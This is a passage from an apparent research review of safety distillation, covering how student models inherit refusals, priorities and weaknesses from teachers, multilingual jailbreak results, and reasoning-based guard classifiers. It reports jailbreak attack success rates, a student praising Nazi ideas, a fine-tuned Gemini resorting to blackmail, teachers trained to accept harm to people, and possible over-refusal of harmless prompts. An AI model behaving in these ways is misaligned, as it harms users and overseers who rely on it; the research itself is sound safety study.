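| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
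| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

The headline rise of 16.6 points comes from the worst of Gemma's five runs. The average over those runs was 19.7%, still a rise of nearly 15 points. Qwen's smaller rise was also consistent across runs, but Llama's four runs ranged from 11.7% to 13.9%, on either side of where it started. Larger students followed a similar pattern by family, with a rise of 6.8 points for Gemma-3-12B and 0.9 for Qwen3-14B, though Llama-2-13B did worse than the newer Llama model, with a rise of 8.4. Full fine-tuning took Gemma-2-2B to 19.8%, so LoRA doesn't explain the damage.

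The researchers attribute much of it to borderline refusals, which make up about a third of the answers and discuss a sensitive subject carefully without quite doing anything harmful. One prompt asks whether Hitler had some good ideas. The teacher's answer mentions motorways and employment but stresses that they can't be separated from genocide. After training, Gemma answered the same question by listing ideas that "resonated" with Germans, including antisemitism. It had learned to discuss the subject in a balanced tone but not where to stop. This resembles the harm from weak vacillation in R1's traces and is what the style view would predict.

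Dropping the borderline answers reversed the damage for two students and roughly halved it for Gemma. But the filter seems to have kept only simple refusals, which would also exclude the 9.7% of the teacher's answers labeled "neither", a category that includes irrelevant answers and outright compliance. Some of the improvement may therefore come from no longer teaching the students to comply.

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, drew their prompts from the same training collection and got a different result from ordinary fine-tuning. On MultiJail, the failure rate fell from 21.2% to 8.5% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 21.7% to 17.1% for Qwen3-8B. They used GPT-4o to prepare the safe responses, trained on only four languages, and counted unintelligible answers as failures, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. Still,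 multilingual distillation doesn't have to make these students less safe, though it may harm them in other ways. Llama's accuracy on a multilingual knowledge test fell from 48.2% to 17.7%.

### Carrying a refusal into another language

A model can look safe in a language because it can hardly write in that language. Before training, 87% of Qwen3-8B's answers to the Swahili prompts in the study by Zhang, Liu and colleagues were invalid. Training turned about a tenth of its answers from invalid to intelligible, and the share of unsafe answers rose by a similar amount. Llama, however, gave slightly fewer unsafe answers in both Swahili and Javanese after training.

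Even if a model is fluent in a language, harmful requests in that language may not trigger its refusals. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compared models' internal refusal signals in English with those in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. For most model-language pairs, harmful prompts produced less than 10% of the signal they produced in English.

In *ACTR*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that better reasoning did little to make Qwen3-8B and Gemma4-12B safer in languages other than English. These models often reason in English whatever the language of the prompt. The researchers took harmful prompts in six other languages and replaced each reasoning trace with the one the model wrote for the English version of the prompt. Average attack success fell only from 16.1% to 16.0% for Qwen and from 8.4% to 8.0% for Gemma. In Nepali, 14% of Qwen's responses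 to one benchmark paired a safe trace with an unsafe answer, compared with none in English.

One training method rewards the model when its answer agrees with its reasoning trace, whether or not either is safe. In four languages left out of this training, the average attack success rate against Qwen fell from 23.5% to 1.3%. Qwen's reasoning in those languages presumably already supported refusal, and the training only had to make its answers follow that reasoning.

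Qin and colleagues used a model's English safeguards more directly. Their teacher is a frozen copy of the student that also sees the English version of the request and an instruction to reason in English. The student sees only the original request and learns to match the teacher. Llama's failure rate in Swahili, a language it hadn't trained on, fell from 69.5% to 4.1%, and its general knowledge stayed intact. No outside model wrote any of the responses, so this is some of the best evidence for latent knowledge. That explanation has a limit, though, because the method needs a model that is already safe in English.

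*Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”*, by Al Sahili, reports a small experiment with distilled safety traces. It used STAR-1 to train a 1.5-billion-parameter R1-distilled model that reasons in the user's language, and tested it in English, Thai, Spanish, French and Hindi. The average safety rate on StrongREJECT rose from 37.4% before training to 66.0% with the English data, to 80.5% with translated prompts and English traces, and to 82.6% with both prompts and traces translated.

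Most of the gain comes from translating the prompts, although Al Sahili emphasizes the value of translating the traces. Adding languages may also have multiplied the number of training examples, which could explain why the translated data often helped in English too. The experiment does show that a good part of the effect of training on English traces alone carried over to other languages, at least for direct requests.

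### What remains untested

Few of these studies leave a topic out of safety training to test whether the student can handle it. Researchers could easily remove one of STAR-1's eight categories, such as privacy, train on the other seven, and check whether the student still refuses requests for a stranger's medical records. The student would still have learned a lot about privacy in pretraining, however. Testing it on a harm that emerged after pretraining, or one that depends on facts given in the prompt, would better distinguish judgment from latent knowledge.

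Conflicts that a policy doesn't resolve are harder to test because there is no agreed answer to grade against. Researchers could instead ask people to judge the students' reasons, or change one fact at a time and check whether the verdict changes when it should. Researchers have run similar tests in which they change the written policy, but mainly on classifiers.

Nearly all the prompts in the tests of disguises and languages are harmful, and the checks for over-refusal mostly use plain English questions. A student that refused every encrypted prompt, or every prompt in Swahili, would therefore get a perfect score on the harmful ones. To rule this out, researchers would need to encrypt harmless questions in the same way, or translate them into the same languages, and count how many the student answers.

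## What a student takes from its teacher and keeps from its base model

If students inherit their teacher's judgment, a large model that rarely helps with harmful requests should write better safety traces than a small one that often does, and its students should end up safer. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) tested this prediction with seven teachers and six students in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*.

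The teachers were the six R1-distilled models and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen family. The students were ordinary chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The prompts came from STAR-41K, the pool of harmful instructions from which STAR-1's 1,000 examples were drawn. Each prompt given to a teacher included the matching safety policy. Llama Guard filtered out harmful responses, and the students trained on the rest with LoRA.

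### Safer teachers, but not safer students

Larger teachers gave fewer harmful responses to the training prompts. The table shows the ASR of the students of five R1-distilled teachers, averaged over WildJailbreak, StrongREJECT and DAN (a set of 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people have used in practice).

| Teacher | Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B | Llama 1B | Gemma 1B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
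| None (untrained) | 48.8% | 39.6% | 21.5% | – | 31.7% | 35.0% |
| Qwen, 1.5B | 14.5% | 22.3% | 19.3% | 17.6% | 17.3% | 17.5% |
| Qwen, 7B | 16.3% | 21.2% | 20.8% | 24.6% | 23.0% | 17.7% |
| Llama, 8B | 12.8% | 22.4% | 12.8% | 37.1% | 22.5% | 9.1% |
| Qwen, 14B | 13.6% | 20.4% | 36.6% | 22.7% | 21.7% | 13.6% |
| Qwen, 32B | 15.3% | 22.1% | 26.3% | 25.4% | 30.6% | 18.8% |

Averaged over the six students, the smallest of these teachers gave the lowest ASR (18.1%) and the largest gave the highest (23.1%). But no teacher was best for every student. The Llama teacher produced both the safest and the least safe trained students in the table. The Llama student was the safest before training, and two of the teachers made it less safe.

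A shared model family explains at most some of these results. The Llama student did best with the Llama teacher, but the 14-billion-parameter Qwen student also did best with the Llama teacher, even though it shares a base model with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen teacher.

This is a weaker test of the judgment view than it seems, because Llama Guard removed the harmful responses before the students were trained. A teacher's failures therefore mostly reduced the number of examples it contributed. Still, a teacher with better judgment should also give better reasons in the responses that pass the filter, and the students of larger teachers don't seem to have benefited from them.

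Strong students lost much of their general ability when they learned from weak teachers. After training on the smallest teacher's traces, the 14-billion-parameter student solved 44.2% of the grade-school mathematics problems in GSM8K and correctly answered 27.4% of a selection of MMLU questions. With the 32-billion-parameter teacher, it scored 87.1% and 75.3%. Pathmanathan and Huang report that the student lost 48% to 57% of its original ability with the smallest teacher.

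After training with the smallest teacher, the 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 12.6% on MMLU, about half the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. It must often have failed to give a usable answer, so lost knowledge probably isn't the only reason for the low score. The researchers capped responses at 2,048 tokens, and a student that had learned to write long responses could have reached the cap before answering.

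The same problem could make such a student look safe, since a model that can't finish a mathematics problem may not finish instructions for making a weapon either. The study didn't test students on harmless requests that look harmful, so it also can't show which teachers simply made their students more cautious.

### Unsafe answers resemble the original student

Pathmanathan and Huang next sampled eight answers to each harmful prompt from students of the 14-billion-parameter teacher. For many prompts that had drawn an unsafe answer on a single try, more than half of the eight answers were safe. If a student answers a prompt unsafely 30% of the time, for example, five or more of eight samples will be unsafe only about 6% of the time.

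Requiring a majority of safe answers is much stricter than the earlier test, which required only one safe answer in 64 samples. So these students could often respond safely to prompts they had failed. This fits the latent-knowledge view, although the safety training may have supplied some of that ability.

The researchers suspected that the unsafe answers came from behavior left over from before the student's safety training. To check, they gave each prompt and answer to both the trained student and its original version, and measured the average KL divergence between their next-token predictions. The divergence tended to be lower for unsafe answers, meaning the trained student's predictions were closer to the original version's on those answers.

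Most tokens in an answer have little to do with safety, however, so an average over all of them is noisy. A comparison of the two models' hidden states at the last token of the answer separated safe from unsafe answers better. If $h_{\text{new}}$ and $h_{\text{old}}$ are those hidden states at a chosen layer, their cosine similarity is

$$s = \frac{h_{\text{new}} \cdot h_{\text{old}}}{\|h_{\text{new}}\|\,\|h_{\text{old}}\|}.$$

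Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For instance, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a similarity of 0.6. Unsafe answers tended to have higher similarity.

This suggests a way to choose among answers without a guard model. The student generates eight answers, both versions of the model process each one, and the user gets the answer with the lowest similarity. With three answers whose similarities are 0.91, 0.84 and 0.62, the user would get the third.

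The table compares this rule with others, averaged over all teacher-student pairs. The figures are relative reductions compared with a single answer, so a fall in ASR from 20% to 15% counts as 25%, and negative figures are increases. Self-certainty chooses the answer for which the student's predictions are most confident.

| Rule for choosing | ASR, DAN | ASR, WildJailbreak | ASR, StrongREJECT | GSM8K accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
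|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −1.5% | 0.3% | −2.6% | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Self-certainty | −46.2% | −75.5% | −87.2% | −6.0% | 5.8% |
| Highest KL divergence | 19.1% | 17.0% | 31.9% | 29.8% | 36.4% |
| Lowest similarity, layer 12 | 28.2% | 31.3% | 35.4% | 7.6% | 11.4% |
| Lowest similarity, best layer | 42.2% | 47.5% | 56.3% | −7.8% | −17.6% |

The last row is an upper bound because it uses whichever layer worked best for each model on each benchmark. The layer-12 row is closer to what a developer could expect. Pathmanathan and Huang describe the loss of general ability at layer 12 as minimal, which seems generous. When the teacher and student both had 14 billion parameters, the rule cut the ASR on StrongREJECT from 11.8% to 1.5%, but it also lowered MMLU accuracy from 59.8% to 43.4%.

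These students' answers with the highest self-certainty were more often harmful, as one might expect if the students had learned compliance earlier, and with more training, than safety reasoning.

The similarity rule may simply work by picking refusals. The safety data consisted largely of refusals, so refusing is what most distinguishes the trained student from its original version. The answer least familiar to the original version may therefore be a refusal. That would also explain the lost accuracy on MMLU, where the least familiar answer is unlikely to be the best one. Running the rule on XSTest's harmless prompts would help test this explanation.

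The rule hardly helped when the researchers compared ordinary chat models with their pretrained versions, changing ASR by between −0.5% and 2.3% at layer 12. They conclude that the original model's influence may be a by-product of training on reasoning. But instruction tuning changes much besides refusal, so distance from the pretrained version would be a poor indicator of refusal in any case.

### Choosing a teacher the student can follow

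*EASE* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a small student may be unable to follow a very capable teacher. Its safety training is designed for models that run on phones and similar devices, where long reasoning traces also take a lot of compute.

To choose a teacher, Shi and colleagues had several models write traces for 10,000 STAR-41K prompts, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen chat model on each set of traces, and tested each student on 250 WildJailbreak prompts. Reasoning models were better teachers than ordinary chat models, and smaller reasoning models were better than larger ones. But the 7-billion-parameter R1-distilled model was too weak, and its traces produced a much less safe student even after they filtered out the harmful responses. They chose the 14-billion-parameter version.

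Their second stage teaches the student when to reason:

1. The original student, which has had only ordinary refusal training, responds to 10,000 jailbreak prompts, and a guard model identifies the ones it fails to refuse.
2. The teacher writes reasoning traces for 1,500 of these.
3. The student from the first stage trains on those traces, together with direct refusals of 1,000 plainly harmful requests and direct answers to 1,750 ordinary ones.

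The student should then reason about disguised requests of the kinds that used to fool it, and respond to everything else immediately. Shi and colleagues report that attacks succeeded up to 17% less often than with refusal training, and that the student used up to 90% less extra computation than one that reasons about everything.

EASE assumes that the student already handles direct harmful requests, which is close to the latent-knowledge view, but it relies on a teacher for disguised ones. Its second-stage data has no harmless requests worded like jailbreaks, so a student could learn to reason and then refuse whenever it sees role-play or an odd format, even if the request is harmless.

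Pathmanathan and Huang say that their results contradict EASE on teacher size. Both studies trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter student and tested it on WildJailbreak. In Pathmanathan and Huang's study, the student's attack success rate was 21.9% with a 7-billion-parameter teacher, 20.8% with a 14-billion-parameter teacher and 24.0% with a 32-billion-parameter teacher. As in EASE, the 14-billion-parameter teacher did better than the 32-billion-parameter one. But the 7-billion-parameter teacher did almost as well, with no sign of the collapse that EASE reported, and at least one larger teacher did better than all three, with a rate of 18.8%.

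Sample size may account for part of this. With 250 prompts and an ASR of about 20%, two students need to differ by roughly seven points before the gap is unlikely to be chance. The Maryland researchers used 2,000 prompts for this benchmark and more training data. They also tried students from other families, and the order of the teachers changed completely for those students. A developer would probably do better to try several teachers on the student they plan to train than to follow a rule about size.

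### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The traces in those experiments were about safety, but a teacher might also pass on its values through text that never mentions them. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher model a trait, such as a liking for owls, and had it generate only sequences of numbers. A student trained on the numbers came to like owls too, even though the researchers had filtered out any reference to the trait. They called this subliminal learning. *Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) summarizes the evidence as showing that transfer was reliable mainly when the teacher and student shared a base model.

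A rough calculation shows why a shared starting point matters. Let the student start with parameters $\theta_0$, and let the teacher's parameters be $\theta_0 + \delta$, where $\delta$ is the small change that gave it the trait. On any input $x$, their outputs differ by about $J_x\delta$, where $J_x$ holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's parameters by a small positive multiple of $J_x^\top J_x\delta$. To see whether this brings the student closer to the teacher, take its product with $\delta$:

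$$\delta^\top J_x^\top J_x\,\delta = \|J_x\delta\|^2 \geq 0.$$

So imitating the teacher on any input moves the student toward the teacher or perpendicular to that direction, but never away. If the two models come from different base models, $\delta$ is no longer small and the approximation doesn't hold. The calculation also assumes that the student is trained on the teacher's full predictions, and sampled text is a noisier signal.

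A teacher can also pass on weakened safety through benign training data. Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, made two 7-billion-parameter chat models less safe by steering them, or adjusting their internal activations as they generate text. They then trained students only on benign data from these teachers, and the students still became less safe on JailbreakBench. With Llama-2, the effect appeared abruptly once the steering passed a certain strength.

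### How a teacher's priorities reach an unrelated student

Most of this evidence comes from closely matched models. Tang and Yen tested whether correct answers to ordinary questions can transfer a teacher's priorities to students with different base models.

Researchers trained two versions of Qwen3-32B on 22 short scenarios, each of which stops at a decision. One version learned to continue by accepting harm to people for the sake of its objective, and the other by avoiding the harm. The two versions scored about the same on knowledge tests and refused harmful requests about equally often. They differed on ManagerBench, which puts a model in charge of an operation and asks it to choose between its objective and avoiding a stated risk to people.

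Both versions and the original model then answered science and mathematics questions with step-by-step reasoning. Tang and Yen kept only questions that every version could answer correctly, so the training sets had the same questions and only correct answers. The sets contained no harmful requests and no refusals. The table shows how often each model avoided the harmful option on ManagerBench.

| Version of the teacher | Teacher itself | Qwen2.5-7B student | Granite-4.1-8B student |
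|---|---|---|---|
| Harm-avoiding | 56.3% | 58.7% | 51.5% |
| Original | 50.6% | 45.6% | 44.7% |
| Harm-accepting | 24.9% | 31.0% | 28.1% |

The two altered teachers were 31.4 points apart, and their students were 27.7 and 23.5 points apart. Most of the difference was transferred using questions about subjects like physics, even to IBM's Granite. Transfer was weaker when the teachers were versions of a Mistral model, and the Granite students then hardly differed.

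The students' refusals of plainly harmful requests showed no consistent pattern, as expected given that the teachers barely differed on these requests. In control scenarios where only property was at risk, the students of the harm-avoiding Qwen teacher also passed up more options that served their objective. They had become more cautious in general, as well as more protective of people.

To find the source of the difference, Tang and Yen looked for divergence tokens, positions where, given the same preceding text, the teacher that wrote the response would choose the word it wrote and the other teacher would choose a different one. These tokens made up only about 2% of the text, and most were words with no obvious connection to safety. "How", for example, was a divergence token in 35% of its appearances in the harm-accepting teacher's responses, but never in the other teacher's.

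When the researchers left these tokens, a small fraction of the text, out of the training loss, the gap between the two Granite students fell from 23.5 points to 9.5, and the gap between the two Qwen students fell from 27.7 to 19.6. Leaving out the same number of random tokens had little effect, so these particular tokens account for much of the gap, but far from all of it.

Rewording the teachers' responses didn't stop students from picking up their teacher's priorities either. Tang and Yen had each untrained student model paraphrase the responses, then trained students on the results. In all nine combinations of rewriter and student, students of the harm-avoiding teacher still avoided harm more often. The method described earlier, in which a student rewrites its teacher's safety traces, may protect the student's reasoning ability but still pass on the teacher's priorities.

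The difference appeared even when students wrote all the text themselves and the teacher only scored it token by token. Trained this way, Granite avoided harm 42.5% of the time with the harm-avoiding teacher and 33.4% with the harm-accepting one.

Later safety training only partly fixed the problem. The Granite student of the harm-accepting teacher avoided harm 28.1% of the time before preference training on general safety data and 65.5% after it. The student of the original teacher rose to 72.5% with the same training.

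None of the three views predicts this very well. The responses stated no rule about harm, so the judgment view can't be right that the students learned one from the arguments. The style view comes closer, because ordinary word choices accounted for part of the effect, but copying phrasing alone wouldn't lead a student to make different decisions in situations it has never seen. The third view, that a student merely draws on what it already knew, doesn't explain why it ends up with its teacher's priorities.

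### A trait that did not pass

The company CTGT looked for the same kind of transfer and didn't find it. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) used DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model that avoids or distorts some political subjects, to teach finance to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, then checked whether the student had become evasive about China.

The test pairs questions about China with similar questions about other countries, such as one on the Great Leap Forward and one on the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Four language models scored the answers. On the core political pairs, the teacher was 45.45 points more evasive about China than about the matched subjects. In *Show HN*, the company's founder, cgorlla, writes that every student stayed within one point of its base model. The figures in Penligent's *AI Model Distillation Safety* don't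 quite fit that, with a gap of +0.43 for the base model and −1.39 for the student. But this 1.82-point change is small and in the opposite direction from the teacher's gap.

The founder points out that the subliminal learning research predicts this, because the two models don't share a starting point. Tang and Yen's results make that explanation less convincing, since their students didn't share a starting point with the teacher either.

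The amount of teaching may matter more. Tang and Yen's students imitated thousands of complete responses. In CTGT's method, as Penligent describes it, DeepSeek wrote only a short hint where the student's reasoning first went wrong. The student continued from there and trained on about the next 100 tokens it wrote, in 176 examples. A student that wrote its own hints did about as well in finance, so DeepSeek may have passed on very little.

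The trait was also different, since evasiveness about China shows up only on certain subjects, none of which came up in the finance data, while a tendency to put the objective first could influence almost any reasoning. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* adds that CTGT tested a single pair of models and didn't establish why the censorship failed to transfer. Two weeks after CTGT's release, Staunstrup (2026) reported in *Kinesisk censur läcker in i amerikansk AI* on research with the opposite finding, that models trained on a Chinese model's answers can inherit some of its silence on sensitive subjects.

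Work at Google DeepMind suggests that developers can't count on filtering to remove such traits. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied a fine-tuned version of Gemini that showed confusion about the date and resorted to blackmail in a contrived scenario. They traced both behaviours largely to the teacher that had written the model's training responses. Having a different teacher write the responses to some small sets of prompts removed these behaviours, but dropping those prompts altogether did not.

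Datasets like STAR-1 rely heavily on filtering. A filter that checks whether a response is safe and follows the policy can remove a teacher's bad answers, but it would probably miss a general leaning that shows only slightly in each good one. To test for this, researchers could have two teachers with different priorities write safety traces for the same prompts and keep only the cases where both reach the same verdict. They could then train a student on each teacher's traces and compare the students on trade-offs that the policies don't cover.

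## Small classifiers trained to reason about written policies

Guard models serve as graders and as filters for training data. Developers also use them to screen a chat model's incoming requests and its replies, blocking any text the guard labels harmful. Researchers can compare a guard's verdict directly with the correct one, whereas they have to infer a chat model's judgment from whether and how it answers.

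Most guards apply a fixed list of harms learned in training. A policy-reasoning classifier reads the policy at run time, along with the content, and reasons about how the rules apply before giving its verdict. A company can then change its rules by editing the policy, without retraining the classifier.

Because these classifiers read the policy at run time, it is also easy to test their judgment on unseen policies. The tester keeps the content the same, changes a rule, and checks whether the verdict changes when it should.

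### One conversation under three policies

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B Overview*, which documents a small guard model the company released in November 2025, includes an example that suits this test. The policy is for a customer-support chatbot that helps with computers, printers and software and must not give financial, medical, legal, political or relationship advice. A user gets help with a printer that won't connect to Wi-Fi, thanks the bot, and asks which stocks to invest in. The expected verdict on the last message is "harmful", which here means only that it violates the policy.

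The table shows what the verdicts should be under NVIDIA's policy and under two altered versions of it.

| Policy | Question about stocks | Question about the printer |
|---|---|---|
| Technical support only, no financial advice | Violation | Allowed |
| Technical support only, financial advice not mentioned | Violation | Allowed |
| Investment questions only, no technical support | Allowed | Violation |

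Deleting the line about financial advice should not change either verdict, because the policy still limits the bot to technical support. Replacing the policy with one for a stockbroker's assistant should reverse both verdicts. A guard that relied on a general sense of harm would allow both questions under every policy, since neither is dangerous. If the guard had instead memorized that investment questions are violations, it would wrongly flag the investment question under the stockbroker policy.

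Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, ran a similar test on a benchmark of written policies. For content that broke a rule, they deleted only that rule and counted how often the verdict changed to safe. The verdict changed 64% of the time for Qwen3-4B, a general chat model, and 82% of the time when the same model reasoned first. It changed only 36% of the time for DynaGuard-8B, which other researchers had trained to apply policies supplied by users. When Li and colleagues deleted the whole policy, all three setups labelled nearly everything safe. DynaGuard therefore rarely flagged content without a policy, but often flagged it when the policy lacked the relevant rule.

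Reasoning seems to help here, as the judgment view predicts. The 64% needs careful interpretation, though, because Qwen3-4B seems to have missed most violations when given the full policy. Its figure either covers only the violations it caught or includes content it would have called safe anyway.

Changing the order of a policy's rules shouldn't affect the verdict. Li and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B gave consistent verdicts across different orders 79.6% of the time without reasoning and 89.1% with it. DynaGuard-8B's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2% when they shuffled the rules.

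### Explaining a verdict that is already known

Researchers usually train these guards on existing datasets, where every conversation has a label but no reasoning. They show a large model the conversation and the correct label, and ask it to write the reasoning that leads to that label.

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *GuardReasoner*, did this with GPT-4o and four public datasets. The resulting dataset has 127,544 examples by the paper's count and 127,465 in the public version that later research used. Each example has three or four reasoning steps. They fine-tuned Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to write such steps and then judge whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal.

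A second stage concentrates on difficult examples. The student classifies each training example several times, and the researchers keep the ones where it was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. It then learns to prefer a correct output, reasoning included, to an incorrect one. Each example has the weight

$$\alpha = 1 + \mathrm{Norm}(k_{\text{incorrect}} - k_{\text{correct}}, \gamma),$$

where $k_{\text{incorrect}}$ and $k_{\text{correct}}$ count the student's wrong and right outputs, and Norm rescales the difference to lie between $-\gamma$ and $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.2$, the weights run from 0.8 for the easiest of these examples to 1.2 for the hardest.

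In *Safety Through Reasoning*, a study from NVIDIA, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) used R1 as the teacher. They gave R1 a list of harm categories, the conversation and the correct labels, and told it to explain the labels without mentioning that it had been given them. R1 often mentioned them anyway. The researchers read 100 traces and found this problem, along with repetition and overthinking, so they filtered the traces and had R1 rewrite the bad ones.

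An explanation written this way can't show how the teacher reached its verdict, because it didn't have to reach one. If the label is wrong, the teacher will write plausible reasons for the wrong verdict. The student's training loss also suggests a limit on what it learns. For a conversation $x$, reasoning $r$ and verdict $y$, the loss splits into two parts:

$$-\log P(r, y \mid x) = -\log P(r \mid x) - \log P(y \mid x, r).$$

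The reasoning always supports the verdict, so the student can easily predict the verdict from the reasoning, and the last term is close to zero. Predicting which verdict the reasoning will support is harder, but this is often clear from the opening words. If a trace opens with a statement that the request seeks help with theft, the classification is mostly settled. A student could therefore learn to classify in the first sentence, just as it would from bare labels, and then generate the rest of the reasoning without it affecting the verdict.

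A student can still learn from such explanations. A label gives only the verdict "harmful", while the explanation may add that the user wants to shoplift, that this falls under illegal activity, and that the reply was harmless because it refused. These details could teach the student which facts matter, even though the teacher knew the answer in advance. The labels also allow a student to become more accurate than its teacher. GuardReasoner's 8-billion-parameter model averaged 84.1% on F1, a measure of classification accuracy, over three tasks, compared with 78.6% for GPT-4o with step-by-step prompting. Some of that gap may come from GPT-4o's refusals to classify, which the researchers scored as verdicts of "harmful" or "refusal".

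Explanations can also persuade people. Liu and colleagues had three annotators reconsider labels that differed from GuardReasoner's verdicts, after reading each verdict and its explanation. GuardReasoner's F1 on harmful requests rose from 81.1% to 89.9% against the revised labels, while GPT-4o's rose only from 78.0% to 81.3%. The annotators may well have found real mistakes in the datasets, but they reviewed only the cases where GuardReasoner had apparently been wrong, and they read only its explanations.

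### What reasoning adds when the policy is unfamiliar

F1 treats harmful content as the thing to find. Let TP be the number of harmful items that a guard flags, FP the number of harmless items it flags, and FN the number of harmful items it misses. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, recall is the share of harmful items that the guard flags, and F1 combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,\mathrm{TP}}{2\,\mathrm{TP} + \mathrm{FP} + \mathrm{FN}}.$$

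Suppose 100 of 1,000 messages are harmful, and a guard flags 120 messages, 90 of them harmful. Its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.90, and its F1 is 180/220, or 0.82. A guard that flagged nothing would classify 90% of the messages correctly but have an F1 of 0. However, if half of the messages were harmful, a guard that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.67, so scores in the 0.80s are less impressive than they may look.

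Sreedhar and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama chat model on the WildGuardMix dataset with and without reasoning. They tested both versions on standard safety benchmarks and on two benchmarks with unfamiliar policies. DynaGuardrail covers general safety, financial and tax advice, and attempts to override a model's instructions. CoSA's policies are written for particular settings, such as a game studio or a prosecutor's office, and may permit slurs or graphic descriptions that ordinary policies forbid.

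| Training | Standard benchmarks | DynaGuardrail | CoSA | Average, unfamiliar policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.774 | 0.746 | 0.822 | 0.788 |
| Labels only | 0.832 | 0.871 | 0.818 | 0.845 |
| Full reasoning | 0.841 | 0.876 | 0.882 | 0.878 |
| One-sentence reasoning | 0.841 | 0.876 | 0.837 | 0.854 |
| Both modes, reasoning off | 0.847 | 0.877 | 0.832 | 0.855 |
| Both modes, reasoning on | 0.846 | 0.870 | 0.865 | 0.868 |

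Reasoning raised scores on the standard benchmarks by less than one point (0.832 to 0.841), and a single sentence of reasoning did as well as a full trace of about 15 sentences, much as short traces did for chat models. Reasoning helped more on unfamiliar policies, raising scores by more than three points (0.845 to 0.878), but shortening the trace to one sentence eliminated nearly three quarters of that gain (0.854).

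Almost all of the gain came from CoSA, whose policies can contradict what the student learned in training. On the game studio's policy, F1 rose from 0.720 to 0.865. Judgment should matter most here, so this is some of the better evidence for the judgment view. But F1 on CoSA varied by about two points between runs of the same model, and the gain didn't carry over well to Gemma-3-4B, where reasoning raised the average on unfamiliar policies only from 0.831 to 0.834. Reasoning helped Gemma a little on CoSA but lowered its F1 on the tax-advice policy from 0.874 to 0.745. The one-sentence version of Gemma scored 0.840, slightly better than the full version, although the paper describes a small drop.

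Training may not have taught these students to read policies. Every WildGuardMix example came with the same list of categories, so a student could have learned to ignore it. The untrained Llama model already scored 0.822 on CoSA, and training on labels alone barely changed that score. An 8-billion-parameter R1-distilled model with no guard training averaged 0.836 on the unfamiliar policies, almost as high as the guard trained on labels. These results fit the latent-knowledge view, in which reasoning helps a model use an ability it already had.

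Training on examples with different rules also helps. Sreedhar and colleagues added examples from 1,080 customer-service dialogues, which come with instructions about what the chatbot may discuss. This raised the average score of a student trained on 5,000 WildGuardMix examples from 0.871 to 0.893, the best result in the study.

The table's rows for both modes come from one model, which was trained to reason on half of its examples and answer immediately on the other half. Even with reasoning off, it beat the model trained only on labels by 1.5 points on standard benchmarks and 1.0 on unfamiliar policies, so part of the benefit came from training on reasoning. But the advantage of reasoning during the test was larger on CoSA.

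### Why a few thousand examples are nearly enough

Sreedhar and colleagues also trained reasoning guards on random samples of the data. Average F1 on the standard benchmarks was 0.840 with 5,000 examples, compared with 0.841 with the full dataset of roughly 87,000. It fell to 0.828 with 2,500 examples, 0.780 with 1,000, and 0.746 with 500, below the untrained chat model's 0.774.

The paper nevertheless reports 0.828 for another student trained on 500 examples, with 50 passes over them instead of the usual five. That student saw 25,000 examples in total, the same as in five passes over 5,000, so the students trained on smaller samples may have lacked training time more than variety.

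This makes sense if the student already knows what is harmful. It would then need to learn only the answer format and the dataset's boundary between harmful and harmless, and neither takes many examples. Ten STAR-1 examples were enough to change a chat model's refusals, probably for the same reason.

Sreedhar and colleagues go further and conclude that guards trained to reason need less data than guards trained only on labels. Their tables don't include a label-only guard trained on the same small samples, so the results can't support that conclusion. A label is also much shorter than a reasoning trace, so anyone running a fair test would have to choose whether to match the number of examples or the number of tokens.

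### Removing the reasoning and keeping everything else

In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (June 2026), Na deleted the reasoning from GuardReasoner's public training data. The table shows average F1 over the three tasks Liu and colleagues used, with each result averaged over three training runs.

| Model | Trained with reasoning | Trained on labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 81.35% | 81.42% |
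| T5-base, 220 million parameters | 72.97% | 80.02% |
| ModernBERT-large, 395 million parameters | – | 82.90% |

For Llama, removing the reasoning changed nothing. ModernBERT, which Na releases as LeanGuard, is an encoder, a model that reads the whole text in one pass and can't generate text. It scored slightly higher than GuardReasoner's released 1-billion-parameter model (82.05% in Na's tests) with about a hundredth of the computation. Na doesn't credit the encoder design for the higher score, since ModernBERT is also newer and had different pretraining. Only the Llama comparison isolates the effect of the reasoning.

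Liu and colleagues had found a large benefit from reasoning in what looks like the same experiment. Their 1-billion-parameter model scored 74.7% with labels only and 81.0% with reasoning. Na's label-only result suggests that Liu's label-only model was weak. Liu's 8-billion-parameter label-only model did worse than the 1-billion-parameter one, which was already a sign of this. The larger model's F1 for detecting refusals fell from 87.7% to 56.6% when they trained it on all four datasets instead of one, which looks more like a problem with mixing the data than a need for reasoning.

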